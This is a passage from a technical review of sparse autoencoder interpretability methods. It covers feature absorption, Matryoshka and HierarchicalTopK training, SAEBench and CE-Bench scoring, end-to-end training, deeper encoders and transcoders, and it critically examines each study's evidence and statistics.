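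Feature absorption occurs when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent fired only on that name. Someone reading the general latent's activations might wrongly conclude that the model did not represent Lily as female.

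Sparsity itself causes this. Suppose a model represents animal, mammal and pig by three perpendicular directions a, m and p, each of length 1. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct the words "frog", "dog" and "pig" perfectly:

| | frog | dog | pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | a | a + m | a + m + p |
| Active latents, separate dictionary | animal | animal, mammal | animal, mammal, pig |
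| Active latents, absorbed dictionary | animal | mammal | pig |

In the absorbed dictionary, the mammal latent writes a + m and the pig latent writes a + m + p, so each word activates only one latent. The average L0 is 1, compared with 2 for the separate dictionary, and the total L1 penalty is 1 + √2 + √3 (about 4.1), compared with 6. But the "animal" latent now represents only animals other than mammals, and the "mammal" latent represents only mammals other than pigs.

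In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for two latents, showing that when reconstruction is equally good, both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit favour absorption over separate latents. A wider dictionary has more room for specific latents, and so more opportunities for absorption.

### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested prefixes of the dictionary at once. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the loss is

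L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

where the sum runs over the chosen prefix sizes and L_aux is a standard extra term that helps to revive latents that have stopped firing. On the Gemma 2 2B model, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they need to be useful without help from the rest. The latents after the first 30,720 contribute only to the last.

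In the animal example, suppose the prefixes are the animal latent, the animal and mammal latents, and all three. The squared errors, added up over the three words, are:

| Prefix | Separate dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Animal and mammal | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

The absorbed dictionary does worse because its animal latent does not fire on "dog" or "pig", so a prefix without the dog and pig latents reconstructs nothing for those words. Matryoshka training therefore penalises such gaps, which ordinary training encourages.

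However, this does not guarantee pure latents. In this example, an animal latent that pointed partly towards m and p would lower the total below 4, because two of the three words are mammals. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not ensure the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the loss on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could be present only if its parent was. A standard autoencoder's parent latents did not fire when their children did, while the Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents kept firing. The Matryoshka autoencoder's directions also matched the true feature directions, with only small overlaps.

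SAEBench measures absorption on Gemma 2 2B using first letters. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations finds the direction that represents, say, "starts with S", and SAEBench identifies the main latents, those that best detect the same thing. For each word the classifier gets right, it then calculates how much of that direction comes from other latents that make up for a shortfall in the main ones. If the main latent supplies 0.6 and a latent for "short" supplies 0.2, the absorption score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the main latent is inactive and the other one supplies everything, the score is 1.

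At an L0 of 40, the average was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka autoencoder also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, Matryoshka was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and it took about 50% longer to train. Some loss of accuracy is expected because keeping general latents active uses up part of a limited L0.

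### How SAEBench computes its score

The SAEBench suite has autoencoders for the residual stream of two models, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each model, it covers seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, for a total of 252 combinations across the two models.

For the automated score, Karvonen and colleagues collect activations over 2 million tokens and choose 1,000 latents that are not dead. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent from passages in which the tokens that activate it are marked. Some are the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and others are sampled at random, with more weight given to stronger activations.

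GPT-4o mini receives 14 unmarked test passages in shuffled order and lists those in which it predicts the latent will fire. Ten of the passages are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two come from another draw weighted by activation.

The score is the share of the 14 passages that the judge classifies correctly. A judge that always answers "none" therefore scores the 0.71 mentioned earlier, and a latent's score can change only in steps of 1/14, or about 0.07. The table compares this plain accuracy with the balanced accuracy described earlier, which gives the four activating passages the same total weight as the ten non-activating ones.

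| The judge's answer | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Four passages at random | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Two of the four correct passages | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| All four correct passages and two wrong ones | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Exactly the four correct passages | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third and fourth rows might come from a description that is too narrow and one that is too broad. The two have the same plain accuracy, but the broad one has higher balanced accuracy. The first two rows show that a useless description can score 0.59 or 0.71, depending on whether the judge guesses or gives up.

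The wording of the prompt could influence that choice. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of autoencoders on diffusion language models, prints a scoring prompt that appears to come from SAEBench. The prompt does not state how many passages activate the latent, and it instructs the judge to answer "None" if there are none. But its sample answer, "2, 9, 10, 12", lists four passages, which is the usual number that activate the latent. A judge that inferred the number from this example would score higher when the description was good and lower when it had to guess.

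The figure of 0.71 also assumes that the latent does not fire in any of the ten random passages, which is most likely at low L0. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens, so at most about 8% of random 128-token passages would contain an activation. At an L0 of 320, the limit is about 62%. Unless the benchmark removes these passages, the judge has to identify more of them as L0 rises, including some where the latent fires only weakly. This might partly explain why autoencoders with a lower L0 tend to score higher.

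Averaging over 1,000 latents smooths out the 7-point steps. If scores for individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference between two autoencoders' averages has a margin of error of about ±0.01. That is precise enough to detect fairly small differences, at least between the particular autoencoders the researchers trained.

### The seven designs compared

The designs differ clearly on several of SAEBench's eight measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka did best on five other measures, mostly at L0 values from 40 to 200. These were absorption, sparse probing (which tests whether a single latent can identify a given concept) and three tests of whether different concepts have separate latents.

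One of those three is spurious correlation removal. The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then set the 20 latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the change, A_ablated its accuracy afterwards, and A_ideal the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. A high score means that a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little of the information about profession.

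Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders beat the other designs by 30–40% on spurious correlation removal and absorption. They report no comparable margin for the automated interpretability score, which is not among the five measures on which Matryoshka did best or among the five on which they single out ReLU as worse than the other designs.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka autoencoders with the six other designs in the same suite, again using GPT-4o mini and 1,000 latents. They found Matryoshka latents comparable to BatchTopK latents and more interpretable than those of many other designs. Both papers plot the scores against L0 and describe the differences only in words. The designs probably do differ in interpretability, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka near the top, but the differences are much less pronounced than those in absorption.

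The automated score has much less room to vary, so its margins need careful interpretation. The "none" baseline is only 29 points below a perfect score. If BatchTopK latents averaged 0.85, or 0.14 above that baseline, a design that beat the baseline by a 35% larger margin would average 0.90. That five-point difference would still be several times the margin of error, and it would not fit the description of the Matryoshka and BatchTopK scores as comparable.

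Training details can also reverse a ranking. In the first version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, ReLU autoencoders had the most. They think the earlier result came from the large number of dead latents in the original ReLU dictionaries. An automated score that leaves out dead latents could hide the same kind of fault, since it would measure only the live latents even if much of the dictionary were dead.

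### Why less absorption barely raises the score

The explainer will probably describe the "mammal" latent that no longer fires on pigs as "mammals", because it is shown only passages where the latent fires, which don't reveal the missing animal. The description causes a mistake only when a random test passage mentions a pig and no other mammal. If one passage in a thousand does, the expected number of mistakes over ten random passages is 0.01, which lowers the score by 0.0007. A latent for words starting with S that misses "short" is even harder to detect, since most passages containing "short" also contain other words starting with S.

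The specific latents that absorption creates are also easy to describe. A latent that fires only on pigs may well score higher than one that fires on all mammals, so absorption could raise the average score slightly while making the dictionary less useful for detecting when the model represents mammals.

Results across widths fit this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues tested the public Gemma Scope autoencoders at widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The automated score improved consistently with width, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. If absorption substantially lowered the score, the score should have risen less or even fallen in wider autoencoders, though width also changes other things.

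A random sample also contains few of the general latents that Matryoshka training protects. The first prefix of 2,048 latents makes up 1/32 of the dictionary, or about 31 latents in a sample of 1,000. Even if their scores rose by 0.10 on average, the autoencoder's average score would rise by only 0.003. These latents fire more often than later ones, so they make up a much larger share of the active latents someone sees on a piece of text than of a random sample.

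Forcing more of the dictionary to be general may even lower the score. When Bussmann and colleagues used ten nested groups instead of five, absorption improved slightly, but the automated score and the share of loss recovered were significantly worse. With ten groups, the smallest prefix had just 384 latents. The score may have fallen because more latents had to represent broad patterns, which are harder to describe in a sentence. These test autoencoders were trained on only 200 million tokens, so the effect might differ in fully trained ones.

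In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy with random weights. The autoencoders for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, though they did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. A latent can apparently be easy to describe without representing anything the model has learned, so a tie on the automated score is weak evidence that two designs are equally good.

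### A benchmark without a language-model judge

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to measure interpretability without a language model as a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair describe opposite extremes of the subject, such as an extremely powerful computer and a machine that cannot calculate at all.

For each pair, they average every latent's activation over the tokens of each story, giving two vectors, V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score is the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂|, after rescaling. The independence score is the largest entry of |V₁ + V₂ − I_avg|, where I_avg is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all story pairs. A dictionary does well on both scores if some latent distinguishes the two stories and some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. The final score is the sum of the two minus 0.25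 times a measure of how many latents are active.

The researchers compared 36 SAEBench autoencoders of six designs, all on Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents each. TopK and p-annealing scored highest. The comparison left out Matryoshka because the researchers did not have the SAEBench scores needed to include it, so the study cannot show whether a different kind of test would favour that design.

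Gulko and colleagues present their benchmark as a substitute for SAEBench's automated score. Across 48 autoencoders, the two had a rank correlation of 0.71 and ordered 77% of pairs the same way. But the researchers chose the weight of 0.25 by trying several values and keeping the one that agreed best with SAEBench on these same autoencoders. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55 and the two benchmarks ordered 70% of pairs the same way.

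Since SAEBench scores also tend to fall as L0 rises, subtracting a sparsity term would improve the agreement even if it added no information about what the latents mean. The 48 autoencoders also vary in width, and both benchmarks give higher scores to wider dictionaries. The correlation could therefore be high even if the benchmarks ranked different designs first at a given L0 and width.

The two also measure different things. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, while CE-Bench uses the single most responsive latent for each part of its score, so a dictionary with a few excellent latents and thousands of useless ones could score well on CE-Bench. When the researchers averaged over all latents instead, the correlation with SAEBench fell to 0.58. P-annealing ranks high even though it recovers less loss than most other designs at low L0. This is weak evidence that it produces clearer latents,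 because there were only six autoencoders per design on average and the score includes a penalty that favours low L0.

### One autoencoder for several sparsity levels

Lower L0 usually brings a higher interpretability score and a less accurate reconstruction. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, found a design that seems to avoid much of this trade-off. Their HierarchicalTopK autoencoder uses the loss

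L = (1/K) Σ_j ‖x − x̂_j‖²

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j largest activations on that token, and j runs from 1 to K. Matryoshka training nests latents by their fixed position in the dictionary, but HierarchicalTopK nests them by their strength on each token. With K = 128, the strongest latent must give the best reconstruction it can alone, the strongest two must do so together, and so on up to 128. Ordinary TopK training with k = 128 requires only that all 128 work well together.

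The researchers trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench's interpretability test. They trained separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at L0 values of 32 and 128, and in both designs the autoencoder with an L0 of 128 tended to be less interpretable. The single HierarchicalTopK autoencoder scored almost the same at both values. It also reconstructed activations at least as well as the separately trained autoencoders at each L0.

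Falling scores are usually explained by the average latent firing more often as L0 rises. That cannot explain the result at an L0 of 128, because all three designs have 128 of 65,536 latents active, so the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens in each. However, Balagansky and colleagues found that firing rates in their autoencoder were skewed towards low values. Since the average is fixed, a smaller number of latents must fire much more often. A random sample would then contain mostly rare latents, which are easier to describe and test.

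The steady score may therefore come partly from how the autoencoder distributes its activity, not only from clearer latents. Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires would help separate the two explanations. The researchers suggest that their latents' higher activation strengths may explain the result. It is still one of the clearer differences between designs on this test, because it appears at equal width and equal L0.

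### Later variants and usefulness

C²R, the method from the 2026 paper by Jin and colleagues, reduces absorption without nesting. For each latent i, it finds the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar, and adds a penalty proportional to

ρ²(‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, counted as zero if negative, and ‖Z_i‖ is the length of the vector of latent i's activations over the whole batch. Suppose a feature appears with strength 1 on two tokens. If one latent represents it both times, its vector has length √2, or about 1.41. If two latents take one token each, their lengths add up to 2. An L1 penalty is 2 in either case, so only the batch penalty favours a single consistent latent.

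On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 60 to 120, adding this penalty to BatchTopK reduced absorption and splitting. Matryoshka reduced them further but reconstructed activations less well. The automated scores again showed little of these reductions, and the researchers concluded that C²R did not significantly affect interpretability. However, they tested only 128 latents per autoencoder. If scores for individual latents again have a standard deviation of 0.12, the margin of error on a difference between two designs is about ±0.03, so the test could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

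Even when the score separates two autoencoders, the higher-scoring one may not be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders of five designs on three language models, at six L0 values and a width of about 16,000. They compared SAEBench's automated score with success at steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the higher-scoring autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

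Differences in sparsity explained part of that association. When Wang and colleagues compared only autoencoders with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 but −0.22 at about 520. Each L0 group contained 15 autoencoders from three language models, so the correlations for individual groups are uncertain. There is little evidence that, at matched L0, choosing the design with the higher automated score would produce better steering.

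Researchers developing new designs have also run into SAEBench's limits. The blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes changes that let an encoder take more than one step to work out which latents should be active. Its author tried to confirm the improvement on language models with SAEBench but had not obtained decisive results.

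## End-to-end training and deeper encoders

The autoencoders compared so far all learn to reconstruct activations, and nearly all have a single-layer encoder. End-to-end training instead trains the dictionary to preserve the language model's output. A deeper encoder uses more computation to determine which latents fire. Each change has raised interpretability scores in at least one experiment, but the gain from end-to-end training depends on how researchers pair the dictionaries for comparison, and nobody has yet explained the larger gain from a deeper encoder.

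### Training on the model's output

An ordinary autoencoder may spend latents on parts of an activation vector that are large but hardly affect what the model predicts. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to prevent this by changing the loss. They trained ReLU autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with three losses:

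L_local = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁

L_KL = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

L_combined = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + (β / (L − l)) Σ_k ‖â_k − a_k‖²

a is the activation vector at layer l of a model with L layers, â is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and φ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. y and ŷ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after â replaces a. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The sum in the combined loss compares activations in the layers after l with and without the dictionary in place, and β sets its weight. The language model stays frozen.

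The local loss is the standard one. The pure KL loss does not require â to resemble a, so the later layers can produce the same output through different activations. This seems to have happened, since the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the local loss, and training runs with different random seeds produced quite different latents. The combined loss largely fixed both problems.

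At a given L0, both end-to-end losses raised prediction loss less than 45% as much as the local loss did, but training with them took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

### Equal L0 or equal loss increase

Braun and colleagues scored about 200 random latents per dictionary by simulation. GPT-4 Turbo described each latent from five of its strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted its activations on 20 strongly activating examples. As in the Gemma 2 9B study, the test included no passages where the latent was inactive.

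They compared the combined loss with the local loss at three layers, once with pairs of dictionaries that had similar L0 and once with pairs that had similar loss increases. A positive difference means the combined loss did better.

| Matched on | Layer | L0 (combined, local) | Loss increase (combined, local) | Score difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 18, 18 | 0.039, 0.101 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
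| L0 | 6 | 37, 43 | 0.124, 0.228 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| L0 | 10 | 70, 75 | 0.144, 0.202 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Loss increase | 2 | 36, 74 | 0.015, 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Loss increase | 6 | 37, 69 | 0.124, 0.144 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Loss increase | 10 | 70, 163 | 0.144, 0.122 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At similar L0, there was no detectable difference. At similar loss increase, the combined loss scored higher in layers 2 and 6, with p-values of about 0.006 and 0.0004, which remain significant after correcting for six comparisons.

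At layer 6, the result depends on how the dictionaries are matched. Both rows use the same combined-loss dictionary but compare it with different local ones. It ties with a local dictionary that uses 43 latents per token and beats one that uses 69. The sparser local dictionary must therefore have scored about 0.11 higher than the denser one, which is as large as the gain from switching from the denser one to the combined loss.

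At a loss increase of about 0.13 in layer 6, the combined loss gives fewer active latents, and they are easier to describe. But sparsity can raise scores in any design, so testing whether end-to-end training itself makes latents clearer requires a comparison at equal L0. That comparison shows no gain in clarity, although the combined-loss dictionary preserves the model's predictions much better. Anthropic's August 2024 comparison matched designs on reconstruction error, so its score differences may also reflect sparsity.

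Matching on the number of living latents would give another set of pairs. In layer 2, one dictionary of each kind has about 18,000 living latents, but the local one uses half as many per token and increases the loss almost seven times as much. Braun and colleagues did not compare that pair's scores.

Sparsity is a likely explanation for the gain in layer 6, but it does not fit all the results. The L0 gap was widest in layer 10, at 163 against 70, yet the scores there hardly differed. In layers 2 and 6, where the combined loss did better, its dictionaries had a lower L0 but also fewer living latents. The average living latent therefore fired at a similar rate under both losses, on about 0.20% of tokens in layer 2, against 0.18% for the local loss, and on 0.25% in layer 6, against 0.27%. If sparsity did cause the gain, it was not simply by making each latent fire less often. A weaker penalty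 may also let a local dictionary keep latents for leftover detail that is hard to describe, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also examined groups of latents from layer 6. In one group, the combined-loss latents fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local latents separated phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". Both kinds can be easy to describe, so less feature splitting does not necessarily change the average score.

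Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability. For the combined loss, the intervals at equal L0 rule out a disadvantage of more than about 0.07. They report no scores for the pure KL loss, whose latents differed most from the local ones and changed most between seeds, so the conclusion does not extend to it.

### Later end-to-end work

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a much cheaper way to get most of the benefit. He trained autoencoders on reconstruction alone for 475 million tokens, then used a different loss for the last 25 million:

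L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

He reset α at every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. This brief fine-tuning cut the loss increase by 20–50%. He also trained autoencoders on both terms from start to finish. These had loss increases similar to those of the fine-tuned autoencoders but did notably worse on several SAEBench measures, including absorption and spurious correlation removal.

Karvonen plots the automated interpretability scores without discussing them. His results are a reason for caution about the tie that Braun and colleagues found, since description scores barely reflect absorption. The poor results may come from the training data rather than the loss. Karvonen suspects the cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, so each batch contains many related tokens, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activations from different texts.

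Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) ran a tighter test in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the dictionary fixed and changed the language model. They inserted a trained TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 64 into Gemma 2 2B, then trained small additions to the model's weights to bring its output closer to the original model's. The SAEBench interpretability score was 0.830 with the adapted model and 0.832 with the original. The margin of error is probably about ±0.01 if they used the benchmark's usual 1,000 latents, so there is no sign of a difference. Adaptation raised the sparse probing score from 0.732 to 0.760 and the best score for spurious correlation removal from 0.448 to 0.526.

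Because the dictionary and L0 were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that a smaller loss increase does not by itself make latents easier to describe. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end dictionaries, whose latents can change during training. Chen and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the pure KL loss, with the same L0 as their ordinary ones, but did not score them for interpretability. Those scores would have filled the gap left by the 2024 study.

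*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent release, includes a few JumpReLU autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models that were fine-tuned end to end, but gives no separate interpretability scores for them. For the ordinary residual-stream autoencoders on the 1B model, L0 had no significant effect on the score, while latents that fired more often were slightly less interpretable. Training also penalised very frequent latents directly, which may be why a higher L0 did so little harm. The effect of sparsity on scores evidently varies between designs and tests, so a correction for sparsity estimated from one set of dictionaries may not apply to another.

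### What a single encoder layer cannot compute

An encoder is a shortcut. The older method of sparse coding takes each activation vector x separately and searches for the f that minimises

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. This can take a hundred steps per input, while an encoder learns one function and applies it to everything. The accuracy lost by using the shortcut is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a linear layer followed by an activation function must have such a gap when there are more latents than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. It cannot recover every sparse combination, even when an exact answer exists.

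A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring the usual rule that directions have length 1. The third latent should output 1 on the input (1, 1) and 2 on (2, 2). It should output 0 on (3, 0) and (0, 3), because the first latent can represent (3, 0) alone and the second can represent (0, 3) alone.

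With ReLU, the third latent's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b wherever that is positive. The two correct activations force w₁ + w₂ = 1 and b = 0. At least one weight is then positive, so the latent fires falsely on (3, 0) or (0, 3). If both weights are ½, it outputs 1.5 on each, and a threshold high enough to remove these activations would also remove the correct activation of 1. An encoder with a hidden layer can avoid the problem by computing

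x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is the smaller of the two inputs and is correct in all four cases.

Fewer false activations should make a latent easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues first argued for keeping the encoder simple, on the grounds that a more powerful one might extract features that the language model does not use.

### Linear and deeper encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues compared three models on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder with a linear encoder and ReLU, another with a hidden layer of 8,448 units in its encoder, and a sparse coding dictionary. All three had 16,896 latents and a linear decoder, and were trained on 406 million tokens with the same L1 coefficient.

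GPT-4o described 500 random latents per method, using the ten tokens that activated each latent most strongly and the output tokens that the latent promoted or suppressed most. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged at least five activating and five non-activating examples for each latent, with tokens marked as in a fuzzing test. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall.

| | Linear encoder | Hidden layer | Sparse coding |
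|---|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Average firing rate of living latents | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |

The firing rates follow from L0 and the number of living latents. The L0 for sparse coding counts only activations above 0.00001, because that method never produced exact zeros.

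Sparsity cannot explain the result, because the two autoencoders had similar L0 values and the same average firing rate. The hidden-layer version also reconstructed activations slightly better. Sparse coding had the lowest L0 and latents that fired least often, but it scored no higher than the linear encoder. O'Neill and colleagues think its training was far from optimal, however. The distribution of firing rates could still matter, as it may have for HierarchicalTopK.

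Dead latents are unlikely to account for much of the gap. If the hidden layer's only effect were to kill an extra 11% of the dictionary, and those were the latents that would have scored lowest, the new median would be the score at about the 56th percentile of the linear encoder's living latents. That score would be 0.83 only if scores rose very steeply near the median.

The linear encoder's low median F1 of 0.6 is a bigger reason for doubt. Under the usual definition of F1, a scorer that labelled every example in a balanced test as activating would get 0.67. The researchers may instead have averaged the F1 scores for the activating and non-activating classes. Two of the individual scores they print are 0.899, which is what that average gives for one mistake in ten. Labelling everything as activating would then score 0.33, and random guessing about 0.5. The linear encoder's median would still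 be poor for a trained autoencoder, since Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 on a scale where guessing also gives 0.5. The encoder with a hidden layer may therefore have beaten an unusually weak baseline.

The statistics also contain an error. O'Neill and colleagues report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, but this measure of how far the rankings of several groups differ cannot exceed 1,499 with 1,500 scores. A gap of 0.23 between medians of 500 latents each is too large to be sampling noise, so the error does not overturn the result, but it makes repeating the experiment more important. The experiment used one dictionary per method, and the researchers write that the advantage over the linear encoder "requires investigation".

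In the February 2025 blog post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents and exactly 128 active per token. One had the usual design, and the others had one or two hidden layers on each side of the latents. The deeper autoencoders scored slightly higher on detection and no lower on fuzzing. Because L0 and width were fixed, this is some evidence that the added depth helps, though by much less than on layer 9.

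Abraham did not claim the deeper designs were better, because they had many more dead latents. Adding hidden layers to the decoder also means a latent no longer writes a single fixed direction, so its effect on the rest of the model is harder to trace. He had tried adding layers only to the encoder, as O'Neill and colleagues did, but set that version aside when its dead latents responded differently to design changes.

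Later studies confirm that better encoding can preserve more of a model's behaviour. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of dictionaries with very few learned weights, kept trained decoders fixed and replaced their encoders with a step-by-step search for the best latents. For the most compressed dictionaries, the share of loss recovered rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Higher fidelity does not necessarily make the latents easier to describe.

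A trained encoder may not get much better description scores than an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored nearly as high on automated interpretability, and very few of their latents were dead. If training the encoder adds so little, it would be surprising for one hidden layer to add 0.23 in general, so the GPT-2 result probably depends a good deal on its weak baseline or its particular test.

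## Transcoders and skip transcoders against autoencoders

The dictionaries compared so far all output a version of the activation vector they read, even when their training loss is measured on the language model's output. A transcoder reads an MLP's input vector and predicts its output vector. In the main published comparison, transcoders with a skip connection scored about 4 to 15 points higher on fuzzing and detection than autoencoders with the same width and L0. Few differences between autoencoder designs are that large. It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from predicting a computation rather than from reading a different part of the model.

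### What a transcoder reads and predicts

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP and y the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Others had proposed predicting y from x with a sparse dictionary, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study the idea in detail. Their transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

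ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The original autoencoder differs only in its target, which is x instead of y.

Researchers usually compare a transcoder with an autoencoder on the MLP's output, because both have y as their target. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, write the two losses side by side for TopK encoders, leaving out the biases:

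Autoencoder: ‖y − W_dec TopK(W_enc y)‖²

Transcoder: ‖y − W_out TopK(W_in x)‖²

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the MLP's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. Each transcoder latent therefore has an encoder direction in the input space and a decoder direction in the output space. According to *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an active transcoder latent indicates that the MLP is doing some computation related to a concept, whereas an active autoencoder latent indicates only that a certain direction is present in the MLP's output.

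An invented example shows how this can affect descriptions. Suppose x₁ is 1 for French text and x₂ is 1 for legal text, and the MLP writes a direction d when exactly one of them is 1, so that y = |x₁ − x₂| d. An autoencoder needs one latent, with direction d, while a transcoder needs two, A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which both write d.

| Text | MLP output | Autoencoder latent | Transcoder latent A | Transcoder latent B |
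|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English contract | d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reproduce y perfectly and never have more than one latent active. But an explainer would see both French novels and English contracts among the autoencoder latent's examples, while the transcoder's latent A fires only on non-legal French text. The autoencoder can't separate the two cases because the MLP's output is the same in both. However, an MLP might also turn a complicated pattern in x into one direction with a clear meaning. An autoencoder could then represent the result with one simple latent, while a transcoder might need several for the different ways of producing it.

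Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for tracing how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. If latent i has activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, and a later latent j has encoder direction e_j, then latent i adds

f_i (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of latent j through the direct path along the residual stream. The activation f_i depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Between autoencoders, the path runs through the MLP's own nonlinearity and both factors change with the input. In a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the dot product is a property of the transcoder. It describes the language model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP accurately.

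### The skip connection

To make transcoders more accurate, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

f(x) is the predicted output. W₁ and b₁ form the encoder, the columns of W₂ are the latents' decoder directions, and W_skip is a full matrix that acts on every token. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the average of the MLP's outputs, so before training f(x) equals that average for every input.

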